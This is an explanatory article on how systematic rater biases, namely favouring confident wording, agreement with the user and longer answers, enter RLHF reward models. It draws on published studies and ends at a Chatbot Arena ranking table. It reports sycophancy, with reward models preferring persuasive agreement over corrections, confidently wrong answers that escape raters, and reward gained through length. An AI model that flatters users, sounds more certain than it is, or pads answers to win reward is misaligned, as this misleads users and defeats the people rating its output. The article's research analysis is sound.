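# Systematic Rater Errors That Reward Models Learn, and Whether They Belong to an AI's Intended Behavior

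## How raters' choices train a model and how errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Because a company has no formula for helpfulness, it pays people to read pairs of answers and pick the better one. It then trains a second model to predict their picks, and trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published versions of the method in 2022.

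The method trains the chatbot to do whatever raters reward, including things they reward by mistake. Raters tend to pick longer and more confident answers, they like answers that agree with them, and they often miss factual errors. When enough raters share a bias, the chatbot learns it too, and it is then hard to say whether the company got the behavior it asked for.

The developer is the organization that trains the model, writes the rating instructions and decides what to release. Raters are the people it pays or asks to judge answers, often through a staffing platform. Users are the people who ask the finished product questions. A rater stands in for a user but did not ask the question, usually has no stake in the answer, and has another pair of answers to judge next.

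### From written instructions to a trained model

The developer must decide what to ask raters before rating begins. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the choices: who rates, which qualities they judge, how those qualities are worded, how the developer checks raters' work, and what it does when they disagree. Developers have made different choices. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions themselves and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

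The raters then make comparisons, each a recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt. Developers could ask for a mark out of ten instead, but *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, notes that people find it hard to reduce a complicated answer to one number, that their numbers vary, and that the numbers may not separate answers of similar quality. Choosing is easier, but the record leaves out the rater's reason, so it is the same whether the rater picked an answer for being correct or for being longer.

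If several raters judged the same pair of answers, the developer can take the majority's choice or keep the split. The developer then uses the comparisons to train the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how raters would judge it. The reward model scores answers in the raters' place because people are slow and expensive, and the chatbot produces far more answers during training than anyone could read.

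In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot, a language model already tuned on example answers, to give answers that the reward model scores higher. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. A bias in the comparisons can reach the chatbot this way too.

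### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words: the further A's score lies above B's, the more likely a rater is to choose A. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training consists of adjusting the scores until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible.

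Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, spell out the underlying assumption that each pair has one stable probability that people would prefer A, and that each recorded choice is a noisy sample of it. If this holds, the fitted gap approaches the true one given enough samples.

But "true" here means faithful to the raters' choices. If 60% of them pick B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41 in B's favor. The gap is the same whether B is the better answer or only looks better, because the formula has no term for that difference.

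### Random and systematic error

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not systematic error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, describes random error as variation with no particular direction, which arises when the text is ambiguous or the person judging it is inconsistent. Systematic error departs consistently and predictably from what one meant to measure.

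*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both ordinary rater noise and a biased judge. Each answer is a list of 20 numbers, and its true quality is a weighted sum of them. The simulation models noise by adding a new random amount to every comparison, sometimes enough to flip the choice, and models bias by shifting the weights a set amount in one fixed direction. The noise averages out over many comparisons, but the shift does not because it is the same in every one. Training a reward model on more comparisons should therefore only make it recover the shifted weights more exactly.

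The same is true of votes. If each rater chooses alone between a correct answer and a wrong one that sounds more confident, and the majority decides the label, how often is the label wrong?

| Number of raters | Each rater wrong 40% of the time | Each rater wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

If each rater has a 40% chance of being wrong, adding raters makes the majority label more reliable. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result which says that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. If each rater has a 60% chance of being wrong, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With three raters, all three are wrong with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are wrong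 with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is wrong with probability 0.648. A developer who pays for 101 raters gets a label that is almost certainly wrong, but has more reason to trust it because so many raters contributed.

The raters in this example did not copy each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the general point that averaging does not remove an influence that persistently pushes judgments in one direction, even if every rater works independently. Correlation between raters is a further problem because it leaves the developer with fewer independent opinions than raters. Measuring agreement does not reveal the error either. If each rater picks the wrong answer 90% of the time, any two of them agree 82% of the time, which looks like careful work on a quality report.

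Developers rarely need to collect 101 opinions on one pair for this to happen, because training the reward model pools judgments across many different pairs. If the assured-sounding answer wins in most of the pairs where it should lose, the model learns to score assurance higher.

The error rate also varies by question. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in preference data as typically dependent on the instance, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The same raters could therefore be wrong 20% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. Collecting more ratings per question would then make the easy labels more accurate but the hard ones less accurate, and an average accuracy figure would not show the difference.

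Systematic errors are not necessarily severe, however. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models on ratings of how strongly a rater prefers one answer. One test shifts each corrupted rating by a single step, as if the rater had misjudged the strength of their preference. Another replaces it with a random label. The paper considers random labels a much harder case, since a one-step shift leaves a strong preference fairly strong. A rater who slightly exaggerates every preference does little harm. Bias is harmful when it is tied to a feature of the answer, such as its length or tone, because the chatbot can then learn to produce that feature.

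In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two existing sets of ratings and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic rather than random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that labels depend heavily on which raters are kept, but weaker evidence that the filtered labels are right, since a person can be consistently mistaken. The researchers also grant that random error is probably an adequate model for many rating tasks, where one answer is clearly better.

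Working conditions are one possible source of shared bias among raters. A contractor told Bianet for *Humans in the machine* that, on a leading AI lab's project, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Such a rater may well judge by what is visible at a glance, which favors fluency over accuracy, although the article has no data on the ratings themselves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress changes what raters reward, but so far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

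### What people still rate in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, and for some skills they are not the main one. A Chinese-language article on the training-data trade, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), gives the industry's reasons. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be very useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints the right output, and a model can learn from those checks by trial and error. No such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals to write tests made up of an ideal answer and a rubric (a long list of criteria for a good answer).

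Workers also still rate chatbot responses. The same article describes a worker whose first project was writing rubrics and whose second was judging chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests) that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not specify there whether people or other models expressed the preferences. Neither passage states how much of the reward comes from people.

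According to a 404 Media investigation, relayed by Point.md in *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticize the replies. Internal documents instruct them to train the chatbot not to present itself as human-like or be too agreeable. So developers now also use human ratings to counter a tendency that they name in the raters' instructions.

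Newer sources of reward do not remove systematic error. Automatic checking needs a reference answer, which a person or a machine had to write. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats faults in the checking program as often fixable and wrong reference answers as the persistent problem, and describes real errors of this kind as often systematic. Rubrics move human judgment to an earlier stage, where one person's idea of a good answer can affect every score the rubric produces.

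AI judges are language models that compare or score answers in place of raters. Coyne cites early studies in which they matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks at much lower cost. But a judge learned what "helpful" means from an enormous body of human writing, and its developer may also have tuned it on human comparisons, so it can pick up people's fondness for confident prose from either source. The methodological guide for social scientists gives examples of language models that, because of biases in their training data, score consistently higher than people do or misclassify certain topics every time. A single judge applies the same leanings to every answer it scores, without the disagreement found in a crowd of raters. *ABC-Align* models its biased teacher this way, as a fixed bias with no noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* found noisy preferences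 in public preference datasets whatever the source of the labels.

### Error by what standard

When a model learns a regular tendency of its raters, calling that tendency an error assumes that the developer did not intend it. The label therefore can't be used to show that the tendency was unintended.

The raters who choose wrongly 60% of the time were wrong because the example stipulated which answer was correct. Without that stipulation, we have only a set of comparisons in which 60% of people prefer B, and nothing in it marks that preference as a mistake. If the ratings are themselves the standard, a reward model that ranks B higher is correct, and the only raters who could count as wrong are the 40% who chose A.

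Calling the 60% mistaken requires a standard other than the ratings themselves. That standard could be a fact about the world, the written instructions, what the developer would decide after looking carefully, or what turns out to be good for the user. These standards can conflict. For example, a long answer might be accurate and please the user who asked for it, but break an instruction to be brief. The definition of systematic error also depends on a standard, because it refers to departures from what somebody meant to measure.

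Definitions of AI misalignment depend on the developer's intent in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Its example is a system that gives confident answers that it knows are incorrect but that survive human scrutiny. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, so a harmful bias learned from raters could well qualify, but only if the developer's intent excludes it. We therefore need a source for that intent other than the ratings, because if we infer it from the ratings, a model that copies the raters' bias has done nothing against it.

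OpenAI's statement about InstructGPT provides a standard outside the raters: the researchers' own preferences. A tendency that those researchers would reject on seeing it is an error even if every rater shares it. Anthropic's decision in 2022 to let raters interpret "helpful" gives much less basis for calling their choices errors, and it is disputed whether raters carry out an intention or help to form it. This hardly matters for a wrong date, which is wrong whatever anyone prefers. But before an answer can be called two paragraphs too long, somebody has to decide how long it needed to be, and an instruction to be helpful doesn't specify that.

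## Confident wording, agreement with the user and missed factual errors

Suppose a rater compares two answers about a treaty and picks one that confidently gives the wrong year over one that gives the right year with some hesitation. The rater may not have noticed the mistake, or may have noticed it but thought it mattered little in an otherwise good answer. They may also like a chatbot to sound sure of itself.

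The developer records the same comparison whether a rater overlooked the wrong year or saw it and chose the answer anyway. Only the rater who overlooked it made a mistake by their own standards, since they would presumably choose differently if they learned of the error. The other rater reported their preference accurately, even if the developer doesn't share it. Some experiments make it easier than others to tell these raters apart.

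### Errors that raters overlook in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran two studies of what raters notice and what they reward. In the first, paid raters recruited through the platform Prolific checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, such as a factual mistake, a repetition, a distortion of something in the request, or a refusal to do a reasonable task. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written examples from the same datasets. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

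The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which estimates how much each type of error lowers the score and gives no weight to types that don't help predict the score. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and distortions of the request lowered it too, but much less. Four types received no weight, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so the study provides little evidence about them.

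The small weight on factual errors could mean that scorers missed them or didn't much mind them. Scorers were told to imagine being the user and say how happy they would be with the response. Only the raters who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

The weight on factual errors may also be too low because raters agreed less about which texts contained them (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which texts were refusals (0.94). A regression gives a noisier predictor a smaller weight, even if its true effect is just as large.

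Scores may also understate how much accuracy matters when people choose between two answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores and choices for the same pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The scores and choices conflicted in 58% of the human comparisons. People tended to give higher scores to denser answers but to favor accuracy when choosing. Factual errors could therefore count for more in the comparisons that train a reward model than they did in Hosking and colleagues' scores, although those scorers also saw texts two at a time.

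For their second study, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 texts and varied the wording with a hidden instruction to the model. One instruction told it to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, another to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and some texts had no such instruction. One group of raters scored the texts, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also checked 300 texts themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. These are the percentages of texts that each side marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals:

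| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Distorted request, raters | Distorted request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious texts and at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. Raters had to say whether a factual error was present, not whether it mattered, so the low rates mean they failed to notice errors. Indifference to accuracy could explain this only if it stopped them from looking.

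The researchers' own figures are less precise than they look. The 300 texts were divided over five settings, about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. That is too few to safely conclude that assertive texts contain more errors than ordinary ones. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers knew their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. But bias could account for the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% only if they had invented most of the errors they marked. The age of the models, which date from 2023 or earlier, is a better reason for caution. Newer models may make fewer errors, though the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

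Raters also missed repetition, such as the same item appearing twice in a list, which they could have noticed without looking anything up. In the assertive texts, they marked it in 1.2% of cases, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. In texts written in complex language, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. The effort of looking things up therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The study found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive raters found a text and how highly they rated its quality, and a correlation of 0.53 between complexity and quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether assertive wording raises the score or good answers strike people as more assertive. The two are harder to separate because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a persuasive answer is already close to a good one.

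The hidden instructions are better evidence about causation because the researchers chose them. Cautious texts received the lowest quality scores, while assertive ones scored only slightly above texts with no instruction. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and shortened many of the texts that did answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate a preference for confidence itself.

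### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, raises the same problem. A rater might reward a sycophantic answer because they enjoy agreement or because they don't realize the answer is false.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They had GPT-4 judge which answer in each pair was more truthful, more authoritative, friendlier and so on, for 23 features in all. They then fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices:

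$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly raters favored that feature, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

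With everything else equal, having more of any one feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, so they were rewarding both accuracy and agreement in the same set of choices.

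The effect of authoritativeness could come from raters who like confidence or from raters misled by it, and the formula doesn't separate the two. It compares answers that are equally truthful according to GPT-4, not according to the rater. If a confident tone makes a false answer seem true to the rater, as Hosking and colleagues' error marks suggest, the answer's win counts toward the effect of authoritativeness.

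The agreement feature is also hard to interpret because it combines beliefs and preferences. If a user says they hate cilantro, there is nothing wrong with rewarding a recipe without it, but agreeing with them that cilantro is poisonous would be sycophantic.

Sharma and colleagues ran a second test that gives clearer evidence. They collected 266 misconceptions, including the claims that 5G caused the coronavirus and that every non-constant polynomial has a real root (x² + 1 has none). In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for comment. The candidate answers were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the persuasive answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

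The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because only the sycophantic answer argued its case, and the reward model could have been rewarding the argument. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but on the hardest of eight levels of misconception, it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

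The researchers also asked five raters per pair to choose between the sycophantic answer and the explained correction. Most preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters had no internet access because the researchers wanted to see how well people judge answers in subjects they don't know. Raters with a search engine would probably do better. The difficulty ratings were Claude 2's estimates of how believable each claim was, and the researchers concede that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

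These raters had not written the prompts, so the sycophantic answer wasn't flattering them. Some may have shared the misconception, but the others most likely chose the false answer because they found its argument convincing. A chatbot can therefore be rewarded for sycophancy even if no rater likes flattery, as long as it defends the user's mistake well enough.

### Why raters miss errors

Checking facts takes more time than most raters have. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people used online research to decide whether single sentences from AI answers were accurate. They took about two minutes and 20 seconds per sentence. At that pace, a ten-sentence answer would take more than 20 minutes to check, and a comparison involves two answers. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair of texts, which worked out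 at over £13 an hour. The typical rater must therefore have spent less than three minutes on both texts while looking for as many as ten kinds of error, and can't have looked up much, whatever the instructions said.

Raters also don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them, and recorded the mouse's movements. Three people judged each pair. Raters seldom skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in the answer they rejected. They often seem to have decided partway through. In about half of the trials they reread something, most often in the answer they ended up choosing, so they were more inclined to confirm a choice than to reconsider the other answer.

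Such a reader may well miss an error near the end of an answer, though de Langis and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone did. They found that raters who disagreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who agreed, and took this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily make ratings worse. This is weak evidence, because raters who all skip the last paragraph can agree about an answer whose last paragraph is false. The blurred text may also have changed how people read, since several pilot participants complained that it slowed them down.

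As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of a text, which then affects their other judgments of it. If so, the good impression left by assertive wording could plausibly make raters miss real errors.

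Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with answers that have both strengths and weaknesses, which raters judge by whichever quality stands out. Any rater can notice an answer's tone from its first sentence, but noticing a wrong date requires knowing the right one. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that forcing an unsure rater to choose produces a rating that may not reflect any preference. A developer who offers no "cannot judge" option will collect many such ratings on the questions raters know least about, where tone is one of the few things they can still judge.

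### How raters treat expressions of doubt

Raters seem to penalize doubt more than they reward displays of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that raters in human preference datasets used for training were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express confidence, describes the same pattern in reward models, which gave plain statements higher scores than statements with added assurances, and gave hedged statements negative scores. For a question about the capital of Mauritania, "It's Nouakchott" would score higher than "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" would score lowest. The quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' second study fit this fairly well, since caution lowered a text's score more than assertiveness raised it.

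People take a plain statement as confident even without added assurance. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and nearly as often when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studies reliance in languages other than English.

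A hedge therefore makes people check the answer. This helps them when the answer is wrong, because they may catch the error, but when it is right they only look up something they had already been told.

Zhou and colleagues measured the harm from confident wrong answers in a 50-round game. People gained a point for relying on a correct answer from an AI and lost one for relying on an incorrect answer. For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. That group scored lower than people whose AI sounded confident only when it was right, and the harm continued in later rounds, after the AI's wording had become reliable again.

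A rater may mark down every hedge because they dislike hedging, not because they overlooked something. If they don't know whether the answer is correct, they can't tell a warranted hedge from a needless one, so their ratings will discourage both. A developer who wants a chatbot's stated confidence to match how often it is right would have to reject this preference, but couldn't justify doing so by appealing to what the rater wants.

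Answers from the models of the time needed those warnings. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. With prompts that encouraged such expressions, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

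### Whether search, practice and AI assistance help

Raters miss fewer errors under better conditions, but they still miss some. Jain and colleagues tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The raters, recruited through Prolific and not selected for fact-checking skill, could search the web and only had to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Their answers matched the labels from a more careful group of human raters 75.1% of the time. That figure counts "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so it slightly penalizes raters who admitted that they didn't know.

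Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy to only 80.6%. If raters erred independently and all sentences were equally hard, five raters who are each right 75% of the time would reach the correct majority verdict about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues had five or six ratings per sentence on average, so the shortfall suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

An AI fact-checker with a search engine was more accurate, at 87.7%. It was weakest on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, getting 60.5% right compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and asked people about the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

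They also tried showing people the AI's work in several forms. On the 280 hard sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had picked out as evidence raised this to 73.3%. Using this kind of help in the combined system brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did not significantly improve their accuracy. They were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the instructions had warned them that it could be mistaken. An AI's critique of an answer is also confidently worded, and raters can miss its errors for the same reasons they miss errors in the answer. Having the AI argue both sides kept raters from trusting it too much, but it didn't make them more accurate either.

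Practice helped at least as much as the evidence did. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters later, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Some of the improvement could come from taking more time rather than from skill. Raters completed about 13 sentences an hour in the later round, compared with 25 in the first, although the later average includes people who had AI output to read.

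There is less evidence about experts. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. But people still preferred the human answers most of the time, so style didn't usually override their judgment. The "experts" in Hosking and colleagues' second study were not specialists in the subjects of the texts. They found several times as many errors as the raters did, apparently mainly because they checked carefully. For ordinary factual claims, a developer might gain more by paying raters to take longer than by hiring more qualified people. Expertise should matter more for the harder misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' test, where raters had to judge an argument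 in a field they didn't know.

Jain and colleagues did not vary how assertive the sentences were, so we can't tell from their results whether practice and evidence weaken the effect of a confident tone in particular. They also asked raters only whether a sentence was accurate, not which answer they preferred. Raters who changed their verdict after seeing the evidence had missed something by their own standards, but we don't know how many of them would still have preferred the answer that contained the error.

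## Longer answers, where bias and a real preference for detail mix

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. It is hard to measure because an extra paragraph can make an answer better or worse.

Suppose a user asks how to grow tomatoes on a balcony. A 150-word answer covers pot size, sunlight and watering. One 400-word answer gives the same advice and adds two useful facts: bush varieties need less support than climbing ones, and uneven watering can make the bottoms of the fruit rot. Another 400-word answer repeats the advice in different words. If raters prefer both long answers to the short one, the developer records two wins for the longer answer, although only one of the long answers added information.

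### Why a rater might prefer the longer answer

The simplest explanation is that the extra content is useful. This explains why the answer with two new facts won, but not why the repetitive one did, since it takes longer to read and adds no information.

Raters may also use length as a shortcut when checking is hard. Longer answers often do contain more, so length is a reasonable guide, but it fails on the repetitive answer. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most of the repetition that the researchers found, so they might well have missed it here.

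Or raters may prefer a long answer because it looks like a serious effort, and some may still prefer it after noticing that it repeats itself.

These explanations predict different results for the tomato answers:

| Reason for preferring length | Useful long answer against short | Repetitive long answer against short, judged quickly | Repetitive long answer against short, judged carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
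| Extra content is useful | Long wins | Short wins | Short wins |
| Length is a shortcut | Long wins | Long wins | Short wins |
| Raters like the look of effort | Long wins | Long wins | Long wins |

The useful answer wins in every row, so those results can't help explain why raters prefer longer answers. A more informative experiment would include padded answers and vary how much time and help raters have for checking. It could also pair the two 400-word answers with each other, so that length couldn't decide the choice. To test whether apparent effort affects ratings, researchers could show people identical text after a short or long wait.

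Of the raters who prefer the repetitive answer, only those who relied on a shortcut made a mistake by their own standards. But the same rater may have all of these reasons at once.

### How much length explained in early experiments

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this problem two years before InstructGPT, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), when they used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and they asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

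The summarizer learned to write longer summaries anyway. Raters preferred its summaries to the original writers' own about 70% of the time, or about 65% after the researchers controlled for length. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Most of the improvement therefore survived, and the part that disappeared wasn't necessarily bias. When raters scored the summaries on separate qualities, the trained model improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. A longer summary can include more facts, so controlling for length removes some of the benefit of coverage along with any bias. Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between length and coverage an arbitrary decision.

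They also had raters make small edits to improve summaries, which gave a reason apart from the preference ratings to think the edited version was better, even when it was shorter. A second group of raters preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and a reward model did so 82.8% of the time. When the edit had shortened the summary, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The reward model thus favored length more than people did. People's weaker preference for shortening edits could also reflect a mild length bias, though cutting a few words may improve a summary less than adding a missing fact.

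*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the gain from RLHF could be reproduced by length alone. It used three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. RLCD has no human votes; its creators prompted a model to write better and worse replies and labeled them accordingly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

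Ordinary RLHF on WebGPT increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. To measure other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared reward scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for 2% of the total increase in reward. Few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model, and the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the share was over half with either penalty. These shares describe gains in the reward model's scores, which may differ from what readers value.

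Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing but length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, while an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5, however good or bad it is. The researchers also tried simply sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. For each dataset, AI judges compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts:

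| Method | WebGPT: wins (tokens) | Stack: wins (tokens) | RLCD: wins (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the formula-trained model's answer but did worse, so the judges weren't just picking the longer text. Without the usual penalty on drift, the formula-trained model wrote longer answers on those two datasets but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. If they are right, rewarding length improved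 the content indirectly.

On WebGPT, the formula-trained answers were also about half as long as those from ordinary RLHF and won nearly as often. The hundred or so extra tokens that the learned reward model encouraged seem to have added little, at least for these judges. The judges are the experiment's main weakness, because they were OpenAI models set up to simulate human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may have their own length bias.

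Better answers didn't always have to be longer, either. When the researchers balanced the Stack comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, training produced answers of 148 tokens, down from the starting model's 203. The judges preferred these to the ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. The same balancing made results worse on RLCD, so the value of extra length seems to depend on the task.

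### Holding length fixed in the Arena rankings

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model one overall strength instead of scoring each answer. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measures of style to the formula: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

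$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where β is a model's strength, zₖ is the difference between the two answers on style feature k, and γₖ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a small one, and then puts the features on a common scale. A model's adjusted strength is an estimate of how it would do against others if their answers matched in length and formatting.

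Length had by far the largest effect, with a weight of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. Some models' ranks changed a great deal (several models can share a rank):

| Model | Original rank | Length fixed | Formatting fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
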